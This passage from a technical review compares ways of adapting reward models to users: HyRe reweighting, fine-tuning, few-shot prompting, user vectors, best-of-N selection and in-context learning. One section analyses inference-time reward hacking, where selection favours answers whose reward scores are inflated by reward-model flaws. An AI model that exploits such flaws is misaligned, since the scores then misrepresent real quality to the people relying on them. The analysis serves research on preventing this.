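Lee and colleagues write that HyRe improves on each goal while it "retains or slightly improves performance in the other split". Relative to equal weights, this is true of the helpfulness weights, which raise harmlessness by 0.3 points, but not of the harmlessness weights, which lower helpfulness by 2.1 points. The helpfulness weights look less impressive when compared with the original reward model, gaining 0.4 points on helpfulness but losing 1.0 on harmlessness.

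HyRe's losses are still small relative to its gains. Compared with equal weights, adapting HyRe to harmlessness loses 0.3 points of helpfulness for each point of harmlessness gained, while fine-tuning loses 1.5. Which model is better overall depends on the mix of requests. With these accuracies, the model fine-tuned on harmlessness beats HyRe's harmlessness weights only if more than about 67% of the comparisons concern harmlessness. For helpfulness, the threshold is about 80%.

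However, the table compares fine-tuning on the training sets for each goal with HyRe, which by default uses 32 labels. It includes no model fine-tuned on both sets together, on the same 32 labels, or for fewer steps, and any of these might have done less damage. The experiment shows that fine-tuning on one goal alone is risky, but not that fine-tuning has to sacrifice the other goal.

Reweighting can also greatly reduce accuracy on tasks missing from the adaptation examples. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues drew these examples in different proportions from two RewardBench datasets, one testing mathematical reasoning and the other containing harmless requests that look dangerous. Accuracy on mathematics was 72.6% with weights computed only from the harmless requests and 99.7% with weights computed only from mathematics, a difference due entirely to the weights. When a tenth of the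 examples were mathematical, accuracy on mathematics was 98.9%, while accuracy on the harmless requests fell by less than two points. To protect behaviour that must not deteriorate, a developer could therefore add a few fixed examples of it to every user's adaptation set.

### Few-shot prompting

Lee and colleagues also put labelled examples in the prompts of GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using two RewardBench datasets about refusing requests. These are the accuracies in per cent:

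| Dataset and method | No examples | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-Not-Answer: GPT-4o-mini | 44.4 | 50.3 | 60.2 | 64.7 | 68.7 | 66.4 |
| Do-Not-Answer: Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 | 63.4 | 41.2 | 62.6 |
| Do-Not-Answer: HyRe | 58.6 | 60.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 | – | – |
| Refusals: GPT-4o-mini | 79.4 | 82.7 | 80.5 | 82.2 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Refusals: Llama-3.1-8B | 61.6 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 72.2 | 44.4 | 79.0 |
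| Refusals: HyRe | 88.9 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 95.2 | – | – |

HyRe leads in every column where it has a result, but on Do-Not-Answer it is already 14.2 points ahead of GPT-4o-mini before either receives any labels. Ten examples raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 20.3 points and HyRe's by 12.7, which reduces the lead to 6.6 points. HyRe's results on this dataset also have a standard deviation of about 6 points. On the refusals data, HyRe gains more than GPT-4o-mini, at 6.3 points against 2.8. The comparison is largely between a specialised reward model and two general-purpose chatbots.

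HyRe's accuracy also has a fixed upper limit. Even with the test labels, these heads reached at most 76.5% on Do-Not-Answer. A prompted model has no comparable limit set in advance, and a stronger model might make better use of the same examples.

Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 41.2% and 44.4% with 20 examples and recovered with 40. Lee and colleagues attribute such drops to too much context, but that should make 40 examples worse than 20. A formatting problem in the prompts or answers seems at least as likely.

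Later work confirms that models can use examples in the wrong way. *Using Context Is Not Enough* tested reward models trained to read a user's past comparisons. It swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in those comparisons so that they described a user with the opposite tastes, but 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

The models did use the examples, since adding them raised a Qwen model's training accuracy from 48% to 97% on one dataset. *Using Context Is Not Enough* suggests that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions a user has asked before. If users who choose different answers also ask different questions, a model can learn to predict their choices from the questions alone. HyRe is less exposed to this failure because its update depends only on whether each head agrees with the examples' labels.

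Experiments with newer models have not shown that prompting is better than training. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that a reward model trained for personalisation outperformed OpenAI's o3 with a carefully written prompt. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best frontier model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in each of three subject areas. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, a description of the user and had it choose among 30 candidate texts through pairwise comparisons. It picked the better of two texts 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. A trained user reward model raised the quality score of the selected texts by 15.5% over random choice and took 0.05 seconds per query instead of 1.63. However, that score measures word overlap with a reference text, which is only a crude measure of a user's taste.

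### Reweighting named attributes

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared reweighting with fine-tuning and prompting on newer models. They asked language models to compare pairs of answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. For each of 17 datasets, they then fitted one weight per attribute to the preferences, keeping the model and its attribute judgements fixed. The attributes serve the same role as HyRe's heads, but each attribute has a name and can have a negative weight.

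The fine-tuning baseline was LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small matrices that it adds to them. All figures are accuracies in per cent, and the label counts are per dataset.

| | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting, 32 labels | 66.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
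| Fine-tuning, 256 labels | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |

With 256 labels, reweighting did best on all four models, and fine-tuning made two of them worse. With the full training data, fine-tuning did best on the three Qwen models. Fine-tuning therefore needed more than 256 labels to overtake reweighting on the Qwen models, whereas on Camelyon17 it overtook HyRe with 32 or fewer, so no single number of labels determines which method is better. Reweighting with 32 labels slightly lowered accuracy on two models, which is unsurprising because it had to set 87 weights from 32 answers.

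Reweighting took little compute to fit in this study but takes much more to use. The model judges each attribute separately and in both orders, which makes 174 calls per comparison, whereas HyRe gets all its heads' scores from one pass. Cao and colleagues also compared a version with only six attributes to a prompt that listed the same six as criteria. Reweighting was more accurate on three models and 0.07 points less accurate on the fourth. The prompt didn't specify how much each criterion should count. On Qwen3.5-4B, it improved accuracy while the model's implied weights moved further from the target weights.

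The study also examines reweighting's assumption that people who disagree notice the same qualities but rank them differently. When two models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. If disagreement usually takes this form, new weights are enough to adapt a model. But agreement fell to 68.4% or lower on the correctness of the final answer, factual accuracy and the quality of the strategy. If a model misjudges which answer is correct, changing the weight on correctness won't fix the mistake, but fine-tuning might.

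### Learning a small user vector

Several methods fall between reweighting and fine-tuning. They train shared reward functions on data from many identified people and then learn a short list of numbers, a user vector, for each new person. In Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, the shared part turns an answer y into a list of features φ(y). A user with the vector w prefers y to y′ with probability

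P(y ≻ y′) = σ(w · [φ(y) − φ(y′)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a personal reward. The features stay fixed for a new user, so finding w is ordinary logistic regression. Suppose the two features measure detail and formality, and w starts at (0, 0). The user picks an answer that scores 2 higher on detail and 1 lower on formality than the rejected one. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.5, so a gradient step of size 1 adds 0.5 × (2, −1) and w becomes (1, −0.5). If one of two new answers scores 1 higher on both features, its reward is 0.5 higher, which gives a 62% chance that the user prefers it.

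Unlike HyRe's weights, these numbers can be negative and do not have to add up to 1. A user vector can represent someone who dislikes both detail and formality, while HyRe needs a head that already gives low scores to both. A longer vector also makes the predicted choices more certain.

Barreto and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs. After ten comparisons, the model predicted the choices of 500 new users about 70% of the time. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. The simulation is hard for prompted models because they would not guess that a user strongly likes adverbs. It is also hard for any method, because 13 likes or dislikes make 8,192 possible users and ten yes-or-no answers have only 1,024 possible outcomes.

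One of their baselines raises a doubt about HyRe. They trained a reward model on pooled data that didn't record who made each choice, then fine-tuned its final layer for each user. This did no better than the model without adaptation. They conclude that features learned from anonymous data miss the differences between people. But Lee and colleagues argue that a diverse set of heads makes it unnecessary to know who made each choice. The two results can both be right, because ten comparisons are too few to determine all the parameters in a final layer, and HyRe avoids that problem by keeping its heads fixed. Testing HyRe on these simulated users would help settle the question.

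*Variational preference learning*, from *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), replaces the regression with a second network. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes this network as an encoder that takes a user's labelled pairs and outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the user vector. The reward model takes the vector as an additional input. Adapting to a user requires only a pass through the encoder, and the variance measures how uncertain the estimate is. Training requires several comparisons from the same person. On a benchmark where both methods could run, Barreto and colleagues measured 61.6% for their method, against a published 61.5% for variational preference learning.

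Low-rank reward factorisation assumes that a few shared reward functions can describe most people's tastes. The preference data can be arranged in a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of answers and the user's choice in each cell. The method approximates this table by combining a short vector for each user with a short vector for each pair. *LoRe* (2025) uses this structure, so a new user needs only a short vector of weights.

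*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar system, PReF, which also chooses the questions that would most reduce its uncertainty about the user. PReF did as well with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones, while HyRe benefited much less from choosing its examples. When each user supplied 40 answers, PReF improved little with more than about six shared functions.

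They compared PReF with variational preference learning on 84 types of simulated user. The table shows how often a simulated judge preferred the personalised answer to the default one:

| Answers from the user | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |

PReF and the encoder perform equally well with five answers, but with more answers PReF continues to improve while the encoder levels off. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as much data as PReF to match its performance. In another test, PReF with five answers reached a win rate of 76.7%, compared with 61.9% for system prompts that users had written about their own preferences.

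The main drawback of these methods is the training data they require. Shenfeld and colleagues need several people to judge the same pairs, which few existing datasets offer, so they had to rely largely on simulated users. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on prediction error that falls as the number of raters grows. With a fixed set of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater makes.

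*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier factorisation methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and without measuring uncertainty. The first criticism also applies to HyRe, which starts every user from equal weights. HyRe could learn its starting weights from earlier users, as *One Adapts to Any* does, without changing its formula. For example, a developer could set them to the average of earlier users' final weights.

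*Using Context Is Not Enough* proposes a further compromise, which changes parameters without the usual cost of training. For each comparison, let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal representations of the chosen and the rejected answer. In selected layers, the method adds η v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ to a matrix W, where v is a fixed direction linked to high reward and η is the step size. After m comparisons, the user's matrix is

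W_user = W + η v Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻)ᵀ.

Every term contains the same v, so the developer only has to store the sum, one vector per adapted layer. Reversing every label reverses the sign of the whole change, which is how a model should respond to a user with the opposite tastes. *Using Context Is Not Enough* reports gains of up to 5.85 percentage points over the best earlier methods.

### Adapting without labels

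Test-time adaptation usually goes further and adjusts a model's parameters on new, unlabelled inputs. A common approach is to make the model more confident by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* that this goal is underspecified. They ran one such method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy barely varied, from 0.241 to 0.249, but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy reached only 34.6%.

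As a remedy, they adapt several copies of the network's normalisation parameters, which rescale its internal signals, and keep all other parameters fixed. An extra loss term pushes the copies' predictions apart, and the system averages those predictions. In a test on 15 kinds of image corruption, with images arriving one at a time, a vision transformer scored 29.9% without adaptation and 60.6% with a single adapted copy. Averaging several copies raised this to 62.2%, and adding the loss term raised it to 63.4%. More than half of the gain over the single copy therefore came from averaging alone.

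Without labels, the system has no way to identify the right copy. This weakness showed in a harder test, where the mix of image classes kept changing. On foggy images, an older network scored 33.6% before adaptation and 1.0% after. Three versions with several copies scored between 1.4% and 4.3%, so nearly all the copies had failed together. A few labels would have revealed the collapse, and HyRe's update could in principle weight such copies as it weights heads.

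### Costs and side effects

The table compares what each approach needs for a single new user or domain. The storage figures assume two bytes per parameter for a full model and four bytes per weight for HyRe.

| Approach | New labels in these tests | Work to adapt | Storage | To undo it | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyRe | 1–40 | One forward pass per example | 100 weights, 400 bytes | Restore equal weights | 2.1 points of helpfulness |
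| Full fine-tuning | 4 to a full training set | Many training steps | A full copy, 4 GB for two billion parameters | Reload the original | 34 points of helpfulness |
| LoRA | 256 or more per dataset | Many training steps | Small added matrices | Remove the matrices | Not measured on other tasks |
| Few-shot prompting | 1–80 | None, but longer inputs | The examples | Delete the examples | Not measured on other tasks |
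| User vector | 5–50 | A small regression or an encoder pass | Usually tens of numbers | Reset the vector | Not measured on other tasks |
| Multi-hypothesis adaptation | 0 | Training steps on incoming data | Several sets of normalisation parameters | Reload the original | Near-total failure on foggy images |

For a million users, full copies of a two-billion-parameter model would take up about 4 million gigabytes, while HyRe's weights would take up about 0.4 gigabytes. LoRA and user vectors also avoid most of this storage, so HyRe's more distinctive advantage is that it needs neither training steps for each user nor data that identify the raters. Prompting needs no setup, but the model has to process the examples again with every request unless the system stores the results. Ten comparisons of 1,000 tokens each add 10,000 tokens to the input.

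Every method in the table is reversible if the developer keeps the original model. Reweighting is also easy to inspect, because a developer can log the weights and the examples that produced them. Lee and colleagues suggest a further use in medicine, where a regulator might require a new certificate after any change to a model's parameters. HyRe would leave the parameters unchanged, but reweighting can still change a diagnosis, so a regulator concerned with patients' safety would have good reason to test the reweighted model too.

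## Using reweighted scores to choose a language model's answers

HyRe adapts a reward model, which scores answers but cannot write them. To change what a user reads, developers have to pair the reward model with a language model, whose parameters can also stay fixed. In the simplest pairing, best-of-N, the language model writes N answers and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest.

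Suppose the language model samples four answers to "Why is the sky blue?" and the reward model has two heads, one favouring simple explanations and the other technical ones. The first user's labels disagree with the simple head once and the technical head three times, so HyRe gives the simple head a weight of 0.88 and the technical head 0.12. The second user's labels swap these weights.

| Answer | Simple head | Technical head | Equal weights | First user | Second user |
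|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday comparison | 4 | 1 | 2.50 | 3.64 | 1.36 |
| B: paragraph on how air scatters light | 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| C: derivation with a formula | 0 | 5 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 4.40 |
| D: remarks about sunsets | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The first user gets the everyday comparison, the second gets the derivation, and a user with equal weights gets the paragraph. All three choices come from the same four answers and eight head scores, so a developer could store the scores and rerank the answers for each new user with a few multiplications. Generating N answers in order to show one takes the most computation.

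### The tilted distribution

Theoretical work on selection usually starts from a compromise between a high score and staying close to the original, or base, model. If p(y | x) is the probability that the base model answers prompt x with y, the aim is to maximize the average score minus β times the KL divergence from p. The solution is the *tilted distribution*,

π(y | x) = p(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

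where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1 and a smaller β gives the score more influence. HyRe's weight update has the same form, with prior weights in place of base probabilities and negative losses in place of scores.

Suppose A, B, C and D are the only possible answers in the example, with base probabilities of 50%, 30%, 5% and 15%. With the second user's scores and β = 1, the tilted probabilities are 16%, 49%, 33% and 1%. The derivation has the highest score, but the paragraph is the most likely answer because the base model writes it six times as often as the derivation. At β = 0.5, the derivation's probability rises to 72%.

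Real language models have far too many possible answers for anyone to compute Z(x). Sampling one word at a time does not avoid the problem, because each word's probability depends on the scores of every possible continuation. Several methods approximate the tilted distribution using a limited number of samples.

*Soft best-of-N* draws N answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). As λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N, and at λ = 0 it ignores the scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a variant called Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of answers and keeps the best. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 greater than that of a tilted distribution with the same average score.

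QAlign, from Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, revises one answer repeatedly instead:

1. Draw a first answer from the base model.
2. Pick a random position in it, keep the text before that position and let the base model write a new ending.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, exp((new score − old score) / β) × old length / new length).
4. Repeat, then choose a final answer by majority vote over the versions, or by word overlap between them if the task has no single correct answer.

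A revision of the same length that scores 1 point lower has a 37% chance of being accepted at β = 1. The base probabilities cancel out in step 3 because the base model wrote both endings, so the method needs no access to the model's internals. After enough repetitions, the versions follow the tilted distribution.

Best-of-N has no such fixed target. Under strong assumptions, including roughly bell-shaped scores, Faria and Smith show that it resembles sampling from a tilted distribution whose β shrinks as N grows. Drawing more answers therefore also gives the scores more weight. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a β of about 0.62 for 16 answers and 0.32 for 1,024.

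### HyRe's summarisation test

Lee and colleagues tested best-of-N with HyRe on Summarize from Feedback, a dataset in which people rated several model-written summaries of the same text. Choosing a summary at random gives a win rate of 50%.

| Weights | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Equal | 61.4% |
| HyRe, 1 label | 60.0% |
| HyRe, 2 labels | 61.7% |
| HyRe, 4 labels | 62.4% |
| HyRe, 8 labels | 63.1% |
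| HyRe, 16 labels | 63.5% |

They write that HyRe "consistently outperforms" equal weights, but it does worse with one label, as it did on RewardBench with one of the small reward models. The equally weighted ensemble gains 11.4 points over chance and reweighting with sixteen labels adds another 2.1, so most of the benefit comes from having a reward model at all.

The summaries already existed, so the test measures only how well reweighting selects among them. It also adapts the weights to a dataset rather than to individual readers, who might disagree about what makes a good summary.

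### Factorised ranking

A personalised selector can only help if the base model writes answers that suit the user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (Ma, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tested this on nine datasets of headlines, paraphrased tweets, answers to questions and explanations of recommendations. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 64 candidates for each prompt, which included information about the user. The paper measured quality with ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for word overlap with a reference text for that user.

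Choosing the candidate with the highest overlap gives an upper bound, which was still rising at 64 candidates. The four general reward models tested, each with seven or eight billion parameters, did not select better matches that were among the candidates. The best of them achieved at most 23% of the possible gain over a single answer, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

Ma and colleagues replace the reward model with a network of 2.8 million parameters. As the language model processes text, it produces hidden states, which are lists of numbers that represent the text. The network takes three hidden states, one each for the request, the user's profile and the candidate, and outputs a score. Keeping these separate lets the system compute the first two once and reuse them for every candidate. The network learns to predict each candidate's word overlap relative to the other candidates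 for the same prompt.

The ranker beat all four general reward models on every dataset, with a lead of 0.010 to 0.048 over the best of them. An eight-billion-parameter reward model fine-tuned separately for each dataset did even better, beating a 30-million-parameter version of the ranker by 0.004 to 0.026.

The cost difference is much larger. These are the times for 64 short candidates on one graphics processor:

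| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Write the candidates | 0.65 s |
| Recompute their hidden states, if the system did not save them | 0.13 s |
| Score them with the small ranker | 0.0001 s |
| Score them with a general reward model | 2.4 s |

The ranker is more than 20,000 times faster if the system saves the hidden states while generating answers. The tested implementation recomputed them and was about 18 times faster, partly because it used faster software. HyRe has the slower design because its reward model must still read every candidate, even though its heads need little computation. A developer could try attaching HyRe's heads to the language model's own hidden states.

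The accuracy results are weaker evidence about personal taste than they seem. When Ma and colleagues replaced each user's data with another user's at the selection stage, scores on the three recommendation datasets changed by at most 0.0008. They attribute this to the prompt, which had already personalised all the candidates. The ranker had apparently learned more about what users' reference texts have in common than about how they differ. The same swap barely affected the other trained methods in the comparison, including variational preference learning and PReF. Variational preference learning scored higher than PReF here, the reverse of what Shenfeld and colleagues found, but these datasets hardly test how well a user vector captures individual preferences.

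The ranker also won on BLEU, a second measure of word overlap that it had not trained on, but no people judged the answers.

### Why harder selection can lower quality

Reward models make mistakes, and best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer even when its score is too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

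Suppose 1% of a model's answers are worthless but get the top score because of a flaw in the reward model. It scores all other answers correctly, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Answers drawn | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner is worthless | 1% | 4% | 10% | 15% | 47% | 92% |
| Average quality of the winner | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.08 |

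The average score of the chosen answer keeps rising as more answers are drawn, but its quality peaks at about ten. A larger sample is more likely to include a worthless answer with a very high score, which is then chosen. Random errors in the score don't always cause this decline. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the chosen answer's expected quality keeps rising with the number of answers, though more slowly than its score. Quality declines only if the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

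Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general bound. Let R be the highest possible reward and ε the root-mean-square error of the scores on the base model's answers. For large enough N, the expected loss compared with an ideal way of answering is at most a constant times

R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + ε√N.

The quantity C is large when the base model rarely produces the ideal answers. In the sky example, the derivation has a base probability of 5%, so C is 20 if the ideal answer is always the derivation. Drawing four times as many answers divides the first term by four but doubles the second. Huang and colleagues construct tasks on which the loss grows at essentially the same rate as the second term, so that term isn't just slack in the proof.

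Whether quality declines in practice depends on the reward model. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, answer school mathematics problems and selected from 8,192 answers to each. The figures show the percentage change in accuracy compared with the base model:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
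| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

The pessimistic method replaces the exponential in the tilted distribution with a straight line. It multiplies the base probability of an answer by (score − λ)/β, or by zero if the score is below λ, and sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, raising a score by 10 multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000 under the exponential rule but only adds 10 to the multiplier under the linear one, so an answer with a greatly exaggerated score has less influence. In the table, the linear rule improved the results with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the two strongest.

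Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem shows that, for best-of-N and similar methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as the method's setting (such as N) increases. Quality can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, so the result is weaker than the theorem's name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", suggests. Having only one turning point makes the best setting easier to find, and their algorithm HedgeTune searches for that setting using a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores.

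In one simulation, the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about 50 candidates onward, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ improved average true reward by 10% over ordinary best-of-N. Tuning λ requires true scores, which a developer can get from a stronger judge for questions of correctness. If the goal is to match one person's taste, the only source may be that person, who has supplied five labels.

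An ensemble gives partial protection. If only one of ten equally weighted heads scores a flawed answer too highly, the error adds only a tenth as much to the combined score. But if all ten make the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude in the subtitle of *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Khalaf and colleagues likewise write that ensembles and other remedies have had varying success.

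HyRe's heads probably share many flaws because they use the same underlying network and training data. Reweighting may weaken the protection further, since it moves weight towards fewer heads. The labels also come from ordinary pairs of answers, so a head can get all of them right and still misjudge the unusual answers that score highest among many candidates. The summarisation test varied the number of labels but not the number of candidates, so it does not show how many candidates it would take for HyRe's selections to start getting worse.

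### Signed weights

If a head is reliably wrong, its scores are still useful to anyone who reverses them. HyRe can only reduce the head's weight towards zero. SLOP (sharpened logarithmic opinion pool), by Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, allows negative weights. It combines the scores s_i of several models into the distribution

π(y | x) ∝ exp(Σ_i ω_i s_i(x, y)).

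Here s_i is either a reward model's score for the answer or the log-probability a language model gives it. The weights ω_i can be positive or negative and need not add up to 1. SLOP learns them from about 200 questions with known answers, adjusting them so that the distribution favours correct candidates as much as possible.

In the first test, an image-and-text model answered multiple-choice science questions with help from an artificial reward model whose accuracy Wang and colleagues could set. Random guessing gets about 40% of these questions right. When the reward model's accuracy was below that level, its weight turned negative, so the combined system treated its choice of an answer as evidence against that answer. Without negative weights, the system could at best ignore the reward model.

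The second test pooled four small language models on school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 candidates and all four scored them. The table gives the learned weights:

| Model writing the answers (its own accuracy) | Phi-3.5 | Qwen3 | Qwen2 | Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (43.7%) | 33.9 | 10.2 | 2.55 | −0.04 |
| Qwen2 (44.1%) | 35.0 | 1.94 | −2.36 | −9.44 |
| Qwen3 (63.6%) | 17.1 | 17.0 | 12.7 | −3.55 |
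| Phi-3.5 (81.5%) | 8.82 | 6.12 | 6.81 | 4.65 |

SLOP usually did better than best-of-N using any single model's scores or the unweighted sum of all the models' scores. Phi-3.5, the strongest model, has the largest weight in every row of the table, so much of the gain probably comes from using its scores to choose among weaker models' answers. When Phi-3.5 generated the candidate answers, every method helped only slightly. Wang and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

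Negative weights could help HyRe in some cases. Its worst head on the Java programs chose the correct program in at most 16% of pairs, so reversing that head would make it right at least 84% of the time. But five labels are too few to do this safely. Among 100 heads that choose at random, about three will get all five labels wrong, and a rule that allows negative weights would reverse them all. Reversing a head also reverses its sound preferences, such as favouring readable text.

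Doubling all of SLOP's weights sharpens the distribution, so the weights also control how strongly it selects. HyRe's weights always add up to 1, so they affect only the relative influence of each head. Developers have to set the strength of selection separately, through N or β, and five labels provide little information for choosing it.

### Confidence and ambiguous wording

Some methods avoid generating many answers by steering a language model as it writes. In one approach, a small model already trained to behave well guides a larger base model. In a version called nudging, the small model chooses the next word whenever the large one is uncertain.

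Hammal, Zweigenbaum and Corro (2026), in *On the Rejection Criterion for Proxy-based Test-time Alignment*, call this use of confidence "ill-motivated", because features of language such as ambiguous phrasing can also lower it. For example, a model might split its probability evenly between "Paris is the capital" and "The capital is Paris". Its confidence in the first word is then only 50%, although both sentences give the same answer. Switching to a smaller, less knowledgeable model at that point gains nothing and risks an error later in the sentence. Hammal and colleagues instead propose a "conservative confidence bet" criterion, which outperformed earlier methods on several datasets.

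Ma and colleagues also use uncertainty as a trigger in a version of their ranker that steers a single answer. It steers when the entropy of the next word, measured with natural logarithms, exceeds 1. Three equally likely wordings have an entropy of 1.1, so they would trigger steering. The criticism matters less here, because a choice between equivalent wordings is a good place to apply someone's style. Steering worked about as well as choosing the best of two to four candidates on the short texts and the long answers, and somewhat less well on recommendations.

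Low confidence can also mean that the user's request is ambiguous. We can't tell from the score alone whether the request has several meanings or the answer could just be worded in several ways, and the two cases need different responses.

### Answers the base model never offers

Selection cannot produce an answer that the base model never generates, because an answer with a base probability of zero keeps a probability of zero in the tilted distribution, however high its score. More often, the base model can generate the kind of answer a user wants but rarely does. If it writes such an answer once in 1,000 attempts, 64 draws have a 6% chance of including one, and it takes about 3,000 draws to reach 95%. Drawing more answers also gives any flaw in the reward model more chances to affect which one is selected.

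Huang and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every method that only samples from the base model and scores the results. However much computation such a method uses, its expected loss on some tasks is at least a quarter of ε√C, where C again measures how rarely the base model gives the ideal answers.

Personalisation by HyRe and best-of-N therefore works only if some weighting of the heads matches the user's taste and the language model writes answers that satisfy it. If the model does not write such answers, labels and extra draws cannot make up for that. Describing the user in the prompt, as Ma and colleagues did, can make suitable answers more common before selection starts. If that fails, the developer has to fine-tune the model or switch to a different base model.

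## Experiments on language models given ambiguous instructions

A prompt can bring out answers that a language model would otherwise rarely write, without changing its parameters. On one account, the model has already learned many tasks, and the prompt only determines which one it carries out. Prompting would then be an implicit form of reweighting, and underspecification would limit it in the same way, because a short instruction or a few examples can fit several tasks.

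### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

*In-context learning* is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this ability to the structure of ordinary documents. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so to predict the next word well, a model has to infer what kind of text it is reading. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 made "Polish" the most likely next word.

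Xie and colleagues call the thing to be inferred a latent concept. With a finite list of concepts c, the model's prediction is

p(output | prompt) = Σ_c p(output | c, prompt) × p(c | prompt).

HyRe's combined prediction has the same form, with heads in place of concepts and weights in place of p(c | prompt).

Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, provide a convenient case with two concepts. A prompt gives "The hawk is in the canyon" the label X and "The director is in the museum" the label Y. X could stand for animals or for outdoor places. Suppose pretraining has given the animal rule a probability of 0.8 and the outdoor rule 0.2, and that the labels follow the true rule 90% of the time. Both examples fit both rules, so the probabilities stay where they were. A third example, "The hiker is in the meadow" with the label X, fits only the outdoor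 rule and raises its probability to

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69.

Another such example raises the probability to 0.95. HyRe would update similarly, but its developers choose the starting weights and the temperature, and can read the updated weights directly. In a prompted model, training fixes the starting probabilities, and users can only estimate them from the model's behaviour.

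Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept becomes the most probable under certain conditions. They assume that each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose unseen state determines the next word, and that the concept determines how the state changes. A prompt made of unrelated examples is improbable under this process, since biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Let r be the average log-likelihood ratio per example between a rival concept and the right one. After n examples, the rival's probability relative to the right concept is exp(nr) times its starting value. If r is −0.5 after ten examples, the relative probability has fallen to 0.7% of its starting value.

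r is negative only if the concepts differ enough in the words they predict within each example to outweigh the errors caused by the odd joins between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more words that can separate the concepts, without adding joins. The planted ambiguities of earlier sections violate this condition completely, so more examples of the same kind leave the model with its starting preference. The proof also assumes that the model has learned the right concept, which is the coverage requirement described earlier.

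Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset from such processes. They trained two types of neural network on it, and both learned from examples in a prompt, doing better with more and longer examples. Removing the concept structure from the training data showed that this ability depended on it, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that training on documents with hidden themes can produce in-context learning, but weaker evidence about commercial models, whose training data nobody can describe with a simple random process.

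### Evidence for and against the Bayesian account

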